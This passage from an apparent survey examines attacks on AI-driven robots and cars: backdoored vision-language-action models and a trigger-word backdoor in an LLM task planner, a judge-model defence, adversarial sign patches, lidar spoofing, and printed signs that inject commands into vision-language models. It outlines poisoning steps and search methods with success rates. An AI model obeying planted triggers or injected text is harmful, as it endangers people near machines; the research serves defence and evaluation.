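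Fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor that the supplier planted carefully. The attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time after heavy image compression, and 90.4% of the time after a fifth of the model's parts were reset. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for parts that change unusually little during fine-tuning, but this may not help much because their measurements show that the same parts barely change in a clean model.

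### A backdoor with an off switch

People may notice a backdoor that responds to its trigger every time. In November 2026, Syeda and Elmahallawy described two backdoors that the attacker can suppress even while the physical trigger is present. The first activates only with a particular reading of the arm's joint positions and an instruction that ends with the word DISRUPT. The second also requires a noise pattern over the camera image. If the instruction ends with RESTORE instead, the robot should behave normally.

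The attack poisoned 20% of the demonstrations. Half of the poisoned ones contained DISRUPT and the attacker's movements. The other half contained the same joint readings with RESTORE and the correct movements, so the words were the only way to tell the two halves apart.

They tested SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters, on 100 recorded moments from each of two task collections. With DISRUPT, the first predicted command was close to the attacker's in 63% to 71% of cases. With RESTORE, it was never close to the attacker's command and stayed close to the normal one in 86% to 95% of cases. On OpenVLA, in a simulated benchmark, the two versions succeeded 24% to 50% of the time, depending on the tasks.

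The advantage of RESTORE over leaving out DISRUPT is unclear, because in the version with all three triggers, the model already learns in training to behave normally when DISRUPT is missing.

An outlier detector flagged only 1% to 18% of the triggered commands on the recorded tasks, compared with 96% to 98% for an earlier attack. Two other tests still caught both versions on these tasks, but a defender needs triggered inputs to run either test. One compares the overall pattern of commands with and without the trigger, and the other repeats a triggered input to see whether the same behaviour returns.

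No physical robot has run these backdoors. Syeda and Elmahallawy filmed a small arm swerving and then recovering, but they programmed the movements by hand. Their method also supplies false joint readings at every moment, regardless of the arm's true position. To do this, an attacker would probably need access to the robot's internal signals, and getting it is much harder than leaving a trigger object, such as a mug, on a table.

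### MuTRAP: a trigger word in a task planner

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a language model that writes plans for household robots. The team, from Binghamton University, presented the work at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. The planner uses a general language model on a server, and the attacker can't change that model. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a set of 64 learned vectors that adapt the model to its tasks. The vectors are numbers, not readable text, so nobody can inspect them for a hidden instruction.

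The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies the data for it, in four steps:

1. Learn which pairs of word fragments, added to a request, are most likely to produce the harmful plan.
2. Choose several of these pairs as triggers.
3. Add the triggers to some of the training requests and replace the correct plans with harmful ones.
4. Train the soft prompt on the clean and poisoned examples together.

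In a model with ten hand-picked triggers, an unrelated word in the same position as a trigger set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time, which would soon expose it. Using ten learned triggers instead reduced this to 2.5%.

The attack succeeded at rates from 97.3% to 100% on seven open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. These rates include partial credit, so in a plan to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand, each step counts for a third. Because an incomplete plan loses at least a third of its score, even a rate of 97.3% means that about 92% or more of the plans contained all three steps.

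When requests contained no trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared. In a household simulator, average success on six ordinary tasks barely changed, from 68.8% to 70.7% for one model. Success on individual tasks changed much more. The same model's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television.

For the physical demonstration, the researchers used an industrial arm on a wheeled base, a toy knife and a toy hand. They told the robot to "serve apple herical", where "herical" is the trigger. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and moved to cut the hand. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so the demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan but gives little evidence of how reliably.

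Two press accounts, Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* and Van Wonderen's *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (2026), report a different trigger, "CF" at the end of a spoken request. The paper lists "cf" among the older, hand-picked triggers that its own triggers are meant to improve on.

The attacker must also get the trigger into the robot's instructions, by speaking near the robot or altering the text it receives. According to Gadget, team member Adnan Siraj Rakin considers the attack practical because many robotics companies use models trained by third parties.

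### PROTEA: checking the plan before the robot moves

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence from the same group, takes advantage of the readable plan by using a second language model as a judge. The system first removes objects unrelated to the plan from its description of the room. It then gives the judge one action at a time, along with the earlier actions and the current state of the room. If the judge finds the action harmful, the robot stops. Otherwise, another call to the language model updates the description, and the judge examines the next action.

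Keeping track of a robot's earlier actions matters because steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is fine unless the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier. Altaweel and colleagues had a real robot carry out this plan to show the danger.

To measure the judge's accuracy, they started from 750 ordinary household plans and inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as putting a fork in a microwave. In the harder cases, five or more harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They also tested a simpler method that gives the judge the whole plan and the full room description at once. The table gives precision (the share of flagged plans that were harmful) as well as recall.

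| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 78.7% | – | – |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 91.4% | 53.2% | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% | – | – |

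The step-by-step method substantially raised recall for the last three models, though the researchers show those results only in charts. For the first three, it mainly produced more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, false alarms rose from about 7 to 43 for every 100 harmful plans in the test. The judge flagged a robot walking towards a bin, or throwing away clean towels, because it assessed each action almost in isolation. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model.

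Popular Science quotes team member Shiqi Zhang as calling PROTEA "reasonably accurate". That may be fair for the test set, but harmful plans would be much rarer in daily use. Assuming the test set was split evenly between harmful and harmless plans, the whole-plan method with Grok-3-mini would wrongly stop about 73 of every 1,000 harmless plans. All six judges are small or fairly old models, and newer ones may do better.

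The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves and didn't test PROTEA on plans from a planner infected with MuTRAP. A plan that ends in "cut hand" should be easy to catch, but an attacker who expects a judge could choose subtler harm. Every model struggled most with the loss of important items, such as keys or a phone. The defence also depends on a trustworthy judge, so a company that buys the planner and the judge from the same dishonest supplier gains little protection.

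## Altered signs, false sensor signals and written commands in the scene

An evasion attack works on a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas a sticker used as a backdoor trigger fools only a model that someone has trained to respond to it. The evasion attacker therefore needs no access to the training data or the supplier. A printed pattern, a laser aimed at a sensor or a written sign can be enough, but it has to work at whatever distance and angle the machine encounters it.

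### How an adversarial patch works

To compute an adversarial patch, an attacker turns training around, holding the parameters θ fixed and adjusting the pixels of the patch. The computer pastes the patch into an image like this:

pasted image = (1 − M) × x + M × P

Here x is the original image, P is the patch, and M is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The attacker looks for the P that minimises L(f(pasted image), y′), where y′ is the wrong answer the attacker wants.

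The small sign reader from the backdoor section shows why this can work on a model with no backdoor. Suppose it adds up the brightness of many pixels, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and a typical stop sign scores 4. An attacker who changes the brightness of 50 pixels by one unit each, always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 50 × 0.1 = 5. The sign now scores −1, and the model classifies it as a speed limit. In a random pattern of the same strength, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.7, so ordinary dirt rarely causes the same error.

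A patch that fools a model in an image file may fail once someone prints it, because the camera sees it smaller, tilted or in different light. Attackers deal with this by averaging over such changes, a technique called expectation over transformation:

Choose P to minimise the average of L(f(T(pasted image)), y′) over many images x and random changes T

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) randomly changed the rotation, position, brightness and colour saturation at every step. They could also add penalties that kept the pattern compact and limited it to white, grey and black, so that it looked like graffiti or dirt.

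The averaging changes which patch the attacker chooses. Suppose two patches have these success rates:

| Patch | At 10 m | At 20 m | At 30 m | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | 20% | 4% | 41% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 65% | 70% |

An attacker who considers only the view from 10 m picks A, but one who averages over all three distances picks B. Even B fails fairly often at every distance, which matters a great deal in a real car.

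Eykholt and colleagues made the method famous in 2017, when they published a way to compute black and white stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Two years later, researchers misled the lane keeping of Tesla's Autopilot with small stickers on the ground. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) mentions this attack as a forerunner of newer ones. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign with black tape, and a Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85. The last two demonstrations showed that products on the road could make such errors, but each covered only one product.

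### Test models that are unusually easy to fool

Most research on sign attacks has used academic models, often the same few. Two of them, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, are named after collections of US and German signs. Pavlitska and colleagues compared these two and a third network common in sign research with five general-purpose image networks. They trained all eight on both collections, and every network classified at least 96% of unaltered signs correctly.

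The three standard networks were much easier to attack. Two of the general-purpose networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both subtle and conspicuous patterns, but two others, ResNet18 and EfficientNet, were more vulnerable. The comparison used digital images, with only one prediction reported for each combination of network, sign and attack, so the ranking is only rough.

For a physical test, the researchers printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. They did this only with the three standard networks.

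| Network | US signs, subtle pattern | US signs, conspicuous pattern | German signs, subtle pattern | German signs, conspicuous pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The subtle pattern always succeeded against LISA-CNN when the model was trained on US signs, but almost never when it was trained on German ones. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that dataset size explains the difference, since their US collection has 6,834 images and the German one has 51,839. A 100% success rate against LISA-CNN on US signs, a common combination in the literature, is therefore weak evidence about any other system.

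### Six successes in 90 runs on production cars

The best evidence about real cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), who presented *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from top-selling brands in the US. They don't say which result belongs to which car, but the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

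The researchers tested stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. They rebuilt three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because nobody had released the original code. Since the cars' software is secret, they computed each attack against two public models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would also work on the cars. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright afternoon light, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

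| Attack | Success against unfamiliar academic models, original papers | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | 25 mph sign, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

In both results of 3 out of 6, all three successes came from one version of the attack. RP2 hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs when the researchers had computed it against Faster R-CNN, and in none when they had used YOLOv5. SIB worked in all three runs with YOLOv5 and in none with Faster R-CNN. Overall, 2 of the 30 combinations worked every time and 28 never did, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average published rate of 51.6% against academic models. FTE had the highest published rate, and its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it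 failed against all four cars here.

Three runs provide little evidence about any single combination. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and three failures are compatible with a rate as high as 71%. The pattern across 28 failed combinations is far more convincing. Still, the attack that worked on car 2 is a real vulnerability for its buyers, even though the average success rate over the four cars is low. Wang and colleagues reported it to the manufacturer.

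The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by all five listed brands, one of which they didn't test. They also assume that one model can represent its whole brand.

### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues looked for a reason the attacks did so badly and found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still displayed the sign correctly every time, even after a minute, but Car 1 never did. By comparison, ordinary object tracking, which helps a car follow an object through a brief interruption, typically lasts no more than three seconds.

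With spatial memorization, the car remembers a sign until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes. This makes sense for drivers because a stop sign applies until the car reaches it. A speed limit starts at the sign, so the three cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only as they passed.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign from a car, because the attacker has to fool the car at every moment when it could otherwise detect and store the sign. The other main kind of sign attack, in which a false sign appears, becomes easier because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

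However, memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. Every attack on Car 1 failed even though it has no memory for signs, and Car 2, the only car that any attack fooled, does have one. The attacks may also have failed because the cars' models differ too much from the public models used to compute the stickers.

### Hiding or faking a sign over 30 frames

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if every camera frame gives an independent chance. If the attacker hides the sign in each frame with probability h, and the car remembers any sign it detects, then over n frames:

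probability that the sign stays hidden throughout = hⁿ

If the car recognises a fake sign in each frame with probability a:

probability that the fake appears at least once = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Suppose the car takes 30 frames as it approaches a sign. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames will hide it in all 30 only 0.95³⁰ = 21% of the time. If the car recognises a fake sign in 10% of frames, it will recognise it at least once 1 − 0.90³⁰ = 96% of the time. The fake sign is therefore far more likely to reach the driver, even though its success rate per frame is much lower.

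Real frames aren't independent. Two images taken a twentieth of a second apart show the sign at almost the same angle and in almost the same light, so if the model misses the sign in one, it will probably miss it in the next. The 30 frames might then be equivalent to about five independent chances to detect the sign, or in the extreme case to one.

| Independent chances | Real sign hidden throughout (95% each) | Fake sign appears at least once (10% each) |
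| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 21% | 96% |
| 5 | 77% | 41% |
| 1 | 95% | 10% |

Similarity between frames makes it easier for an attacker to hide signs and harder to fake them. Any rule that makes the car wait for several detections before it accepts a sign has the same effect.

The average can also conceal a weak spot. If an attack always works in 27 of 30 frames but only half the time in the other three, its average is still 95%. The attack then hides the sign throughout 12.5% of approaches if the results in those three frames are independent, and 50% if the three always succeed or fail together. Such weak spots are common. When Wang and colleagues computed RP2 with full knowledge of an academic model, it hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 m, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 m.

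They use a version of the calculation that counts chances by distance instead of by frame:

number of chances = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time the car must detect a sign to store it in memory. With d = 30 m and t = 0.5 seconds, a car has about 4.5 chances to detect the sign at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and about 27 at 5 mph. The slow drives on the car-park roof therefore gave the cars about six times as many chances as they would get on a 30 mph road, so hiding attacks might work somewhat better in traffic than they did in the test.

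Applied to academic models, this method cuts the success of hiding attacks drastically, even when the attacker knows everything about the model:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

A fake-sign version of SIB fooled the model in about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its estimated success with memory was 87.6%. Against models the attacker didn't know, the estimates were 64.2% for fakes and 12.4% for hiding. These figures also come from multiplying chances, so they depend on the doubtful assumption of independence, though less than a count of single frames does.

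Wang and colleagues didn't test fake signs on the four cars. Their work gives good reason to expect fakes to be the easier attack, but 64.2% isn't a rate for production vehicles. Instead of computing a fake, an attacker could put up an ordinary stop sign, or stop a driverless taxi with a traffic cone, as protesters have done. A computed fake has an advantage mainly when passers-by wouldn't recognise it as a sign.

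Some attacks make a car read one sign as another, such as a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Their success would depend on whether the car replaces its stored reading with later ones. If it keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away, where the car first detects the sign. If later readings replace the first, the last one before the car reaches a speed-limit sign decides the result.

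### False laser signals

Many driverless cars also use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It times how long each pulse takes to come back and calculates:

distance = speed of light × return time / 2

An object 15 m away returns a lidar sensor's pulse after 100 nanoseconds. If an attacker's laser sends a pulse that arrives after 60 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point 9 m away. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) explains that the sensor accepts the false signal because it arrives through the same physical channel as real signals.

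One false lidar point has little effect, but several thousand can form the outline of a car. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks could add a few hundred points, while the best current one can corrupt about 7,000, or 99% of the points within an 83° field of view. Another attack removes almost every real point within an 80° angle, so objects there disappear from the sensor's data.

An attacker who aims a laser at a car's sensor from the roadside doesn't need to know anything about the car's perception model. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates such attacks, assumes the attacker knows only the sensor's publicly available scan pattern. Simulation lets researchers compare many perception models under the same attack, but it can't show how hard it is to keep a laser on a moving car.

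A mirror can fool a lidar sensor without any electronics. The sensor calculates positions as if light always travelled in a straight line, so if a mirror deflects a pulse onto a wall, the sensor places that wall behind the mirror. If the mirror deflects the pulse into open space, nothing comes back, and the sensor misses whatever stands behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) confirmed both effects with real equipment in controlled outdoor-style conditions and showed that they could cause hazardous driving in Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program.

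Cars also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan against a map or earlier scans. False points can shift the match, and so the car's estimate of its position. These attacks used to fail in cities and inside buildings, because walls, poles and corners provide many correct points to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports much more effective attacks in such places, made by shaping the false points and moving them over time to suit the matching method.

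### Combining sensors

A car can check its lidar against other sensors. Nagata and colleagues tested this defence using inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and which lasers cannot reach. If the car has been moving at 10 m/s, it should be about 10 m further on after one second. If the lidar match puts it 13 m further on, something is wrong. They report that the check detected the attacks, including their own, and limited the position error. Inertial estimates slowly drift, though, so an attacker might be able to shift the car's estimated position in steps too small to stand out, much as gradual poisoning shifts a plant monitor's baseline for normal readings.

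Whether a sensor attack can hide an obstacle depends on how the car combines its sensors. The review *SoK* (2025) traces how sensor attacks spread through a driving system, and its path from a hidden object to a collision requires lidar to dominate the combination. Suppose a car gives lidar evidence a weight of 0.7, camera evidence 0.2 and radar evidence 0.1, and reports an obstacle when the total exceeds 0.5. If an attacker removes the object from the lidar data, the total is at most 0.3, and the car ignores the obstacle even though the camera and radar can still detect it.

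A majority vote avoids this. Ismail quotes a simplified example from Mobileye, in which the car follows the camera and radar when they agree on whether to brake, and follows the lidar when they disagree. Assume that each sensor misses an obstacle 1% of the time, independently of the others. Without an attack, at least two of the three miss it about 0.03% of the time. If an attacker blinds the lidar, the vote fails whenever the camera or the radar also misses the obstacle:

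1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2%

The vote still protects the car in 98% of cases, but the attack makes a failure more than 60 times as likely. In fog or darkness, the camera misses far more than 1% of obstacles, so the vote would fail more often under the same attack.

No rule for combining sensor readings is best against both lidar attacks that create phantom obstacles and those that hide real ones. If a car brakes when any one sensor detects an obstacle, it is hard to hide a real object from it but easy to stop it with a phantom. If it brakes only when all three sensors detect one, phantoms rarely work, but an attacker needs to hide an object from only one sensor. A late detection by another sensor is useful only if the car still has enough distance to brake.

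Extra sensors also do little to help cars read signs, since radar and lidar mainly measure distance, shape and speed. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any sensor other than the camera.

### A patch that a robot mistakes for its own arm

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models depend on cameras too. Earlier patches against these models were designed to push the output commands as far as possible from the correct ones. Each model family encodes its commands differently, so a patch computed against one family usually failed against another.

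Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, found a clue in those earlier patches, which had come to look like the joints of a robot arm even though nobody had asked for that. Fu and colleagues concluded that a model has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. If it takes the patch for the arm, it plans every movement from the wrong starting point. They therefore compute the patch by minimising:

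total loss = L_suppress + λ × L_inject

L_suppress is small when the model's internal description of the scene, especially around the real arm, no longer resembles the original. L_inject is small when the patch resembles a robot arm to the model, and it alternates between comparing the patch with words such as "robot" and "claw" and with images of the actual arm. When the researchers left out L_suppress, the attack was little better than earlier ones.

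They used the OpenVLA model and photographs of real robots to compute one patch, which covered 5% of the camera image. They then tested it on 12 models from three families, with 500 simulated attempts per model. The table shows how often the robot failed its task, averaged over the four models in each family.

| In the camera's view | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No patch | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
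| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Plain picture of the arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% |

The average failure rate over all 12 models was 63.7%, but rates varied widely between models. The patch made almost every attempt fail on OpenVLA, the family the researchers had used to compute it. It also worked well on UniVLA, except on one of the four task sets, where only 17.8% of attempts failed. On CronusVLA, the failure rate was low without the patch and roughly doubled with it. CronusVLA processes several frames at once, which may make it less vulnerable.

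The photographs were real, but all the tests ran in a simulator. A failed task isn't necessarily dangerous, since an arm that reaches for the wrong spot counts the same as one that hits something. VLA-Hijack gives the attacker less control over what the robot does than the backdoors in the previous section, but it requires no access to the robot's training.

### Signs that give orders

A vision-language model can read, so an attacker may not need a computed pattern. A sign with ordinary words can act as a command, which makes it a physical form of indirect prompt injection. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied this attack in *CHAI*, using models that take camera images and output a written decision about what a drone or car should do next.

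Showing a model a written instruction often fails. In one test, a driving model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that said "Proceed", but obeyed the sign when its colours were changed. Burbano and colleagues therefore search for effective signs automatically. A language model first proposes short phrases and learns from the results which ones work. A second search then tries combinations of phrases and colours. The attacker has no access to the target model's internals, but can send it images and knows the instructions its developer gave it.

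The choice of words mattered more than the colours. On the drone-landing task, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time with poorly chosen words in optimised colours, 25.5% with good words in plain colours, and 72.75% with good words in optimised colours.

The researchers searched for a sign that works on many images, for the same reason that patch attacks average over distance and light. When they optimised a separate sign for each landing image, the success rate rose to 84.35% on those images but was only 48.44% on new ones. Signs optimised for several images at once had a success rate of 71.38% on new images.

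They tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 with 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the landing task, a drone chooses the safer of two roofs. In DriveLM, a car answers questions about its surroundings, then picks an action. CloudTrack helps a drone find a particular vehicle, such as a police car. The table gives the results on images that the search had not used.

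| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer fairly often even without a sign, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points on DriveLM. GPT-4o almost never gave that answer without a sign, so the sign accounts for nearly all of its errors. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. If they are right, more capable models won't automatically be safer, though newer ones may also have learned to disregard such signs.

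The rate for DriveLM with GPT-4o was 81.8% on the images used in the search. The paper reports the rate for drone landing as 68.1% in its introduction but 72.75% in its results. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* repeats the lower figure. In a separate test, the researchers flew a simulated drone along the same route with and without a sign reading "Safe to land" on a roof covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when the sign was absent, but landed on the debris in 92% of runs when it was present.

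The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, which could keep some bystanders from noticing them. In one case, GPT-4o identified a possible collision if the vehicle moved forward, but still chose to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

In the physical test, a second robot car blocked the path of a small robot car in a hallway. The researchers put printed signs on the blocking car or beside it. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other car and 92.5% with one beside it. For InternVL, the corresponding rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These are shares of photographs taken from the robot's position, not of drives that ended in a collision. The photographs without an attack contained no blank sign for comparison, but the model's explanations leave little doubt that it was responding to the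 words.

None of this shows that a production vehicle is vulnerable. In the DriveLM test, a general-purpose model answered questions about recorded street scenes and no full-size car moved, although The Decoder's headline refers to a self-driving car. Burbano and colleagues didn't test models specially trained for driving either. A source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car yet relies on a vision-language model alone to control its behaviour. Mobileye, which has an interest in the answer because it sells driving systems, said that the attack would be a concern only for a car that used a single such model for both sensing and control.

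According to Ismail, Mobileye's cars also compare signs with a shared map and pay less attention to a new sign if other drivers haven't obeyed it. This check could defeat a fake sign that someone holds up for a few minutes, but it could also make a car slow to obey a genuine sign that a road worker has just put out. Burbano and colleagues point out that driverless cars already struggle with workers who direct traffic by sign.

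## How a wrong output becomes physical harm

A misread sign can cause harm only if a machine moves, or fails to move, because of it. Several steps lie between a model's output and the motors, and each can remove an error, pass it on or make it worse.

### From a missed pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose the camera model in a modular car fails to detect a pedestrian in some images. Its output goes first to a tracker, which links detections in successive images into one moving object. Say the camera takes 20 images a second, and the tracker starts tracking an object after three detections in a row and drops it after ten misses in a row. A phantom that appears in only one image is never tracked. If the model misses a pedestrian whom the car is already tracking, the tracker can keep estimating her position from her earlier movement for almost half a second. But it can't do this if the model misses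 her from the start. Waiting for the third detection also delays tracking by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m.

The planner may already be slowing the car for a junction, in which case failing to detect the pedestrian makes no difference. If it plans a path through the place where she is standing, the controller will follow that path, because it only keeps the car on the planned path. A separate safety function, such as emergency braking that uses radar, may still stop the car. A human driver may also stop it, given enough time, but at about 50 km/h the car travels another 21 m if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

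### Half a second at 50 km/h

A car's braking distance depends on its speed v and its deceleration a:

braking distance = v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a firm deceleration of 7 m/s², this gives a braking distance of 13.8 m. Each half-second of missed detection adds 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.9 m to the stopping distance. The table shows what happens if a pedestrian stands 13.8 m ahead, just far enough for prompt braking to avoid her.

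| Delay before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.8 m | 0 km/h |
| 0.25 s | 17.3 m | 25 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 20.7 m | 35 km/h |
| 1 s | 27.7 m | 50 km/h |

The first quarter-second of delay in braking adds the most to the impact speed, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. An attack that hides a person for one second can therefore be as bad as one that hides them permanently, if the car needs to start braking during that second. If the person is farther away, the same attack might do no harm.

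Driving more slowly leaves more room for error. A car at 30 km/h needs 5.0 m to brake, and a half-second delay adds 4.2 m, so it would still stop well short of the pedestrian.

### Half a second beside a robot

A person walking at 1.6 m/s comes 0.8 m closer to a robot in half a second. Safety engineers use the same walking speed in ISO 13855, the standard for how far from a hazard a safeguard must detect people. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies the rule to a camera or 3D scanner above a robot:

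separation distance = K × T + reach + supplements

K is the walking speed, and T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. With T = 0.3 seconds, the person covers 480 mm. If the sensor reliably detects objects 55 mm thick, the rule adds 388 mm for a hand and forearm that get through before detection, 50 mm for errors in measuring position and 55 mm for the size of the object. The total is 973 mm. If the sensor detects only objects of 70 mm or more, the distance has to allow for a whole outstretched arm and rises to 1,450 mm.

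If an attack delays detection by half a second, T rises to 0.8 seconds and the required distance rises to 1,773 mm. If the zone were still set at 973 mm, someone could walk into the robot's reach about 0.2 seconds before the robot stopped.

Some robots slow down as a person approaches, instead of waiting to stop at a fixed boundary. The formula for this method, called speed and separation monitoring, also has to count the robot's own movement. It appeared in a separate technical specification in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, made it binding, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms:

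separation distance = person's travel + robot's travel while it reacts + robot's braking distance + reach + two margins for measurement error

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) rearrange the rule to give the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person. They use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m.

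| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed towards the person |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.49 m | 0 m/s |

If the person's recorded position is half a second old, the robot may calculate a distance of 1.5 m and move at 1.02 m/s when she is 0.7 m away. Even if it starts an emergency stop at that moment, the arm will touch her about 0.3 seconds later, still moving at roughly 0.7 m/s.

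### When a safety function depends on learned software

A wrong output doesn't cause this harm if the safety function measures the distance to people itself. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells where a laser scanner monitors two fields. The robot slows when someone enters the outer warning field and stops when they enter the inner protective field. A poisoned policy or a printed patch doesn't affect the scanner, so the robot stops however wrong its planned movement is.

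ISO 10218 defines other safety functions that work in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues describe a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s, at which a robot moves up to 12.5 cm in half a second, and a monitored standstill, which checks that a stationary robot stays still. Another method limits the force and pressure of contact, using values for 29 regions of the body. Like an arm's built-in limits, none of these prevents a robot from dropping a screw or filling a container wrongly.

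However, safety calculations are starting to use learned software. Parma and colleagues tracked people with camera software that locates 18 points on the body, and checked their positions with a radar-camera sensor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes redrawing the fields using recorded camera tracks of where people walk. Someone who altered those tracks might influence the settings, unless an engineer checked the result against the distance formula.

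A humanoid robot's stopping time is harder to determine because it depends on the robot's stride and on the policy that keeps it balanced. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore uses the longest stopping time measured and doesn't claim a certified distance. A humanoid can also walk towards the person. At 1 m/s, this closes the gap by 1.3 m in half a second, instead of 0.8 m if only the person moves.

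### Why many model errors never reach the brakes

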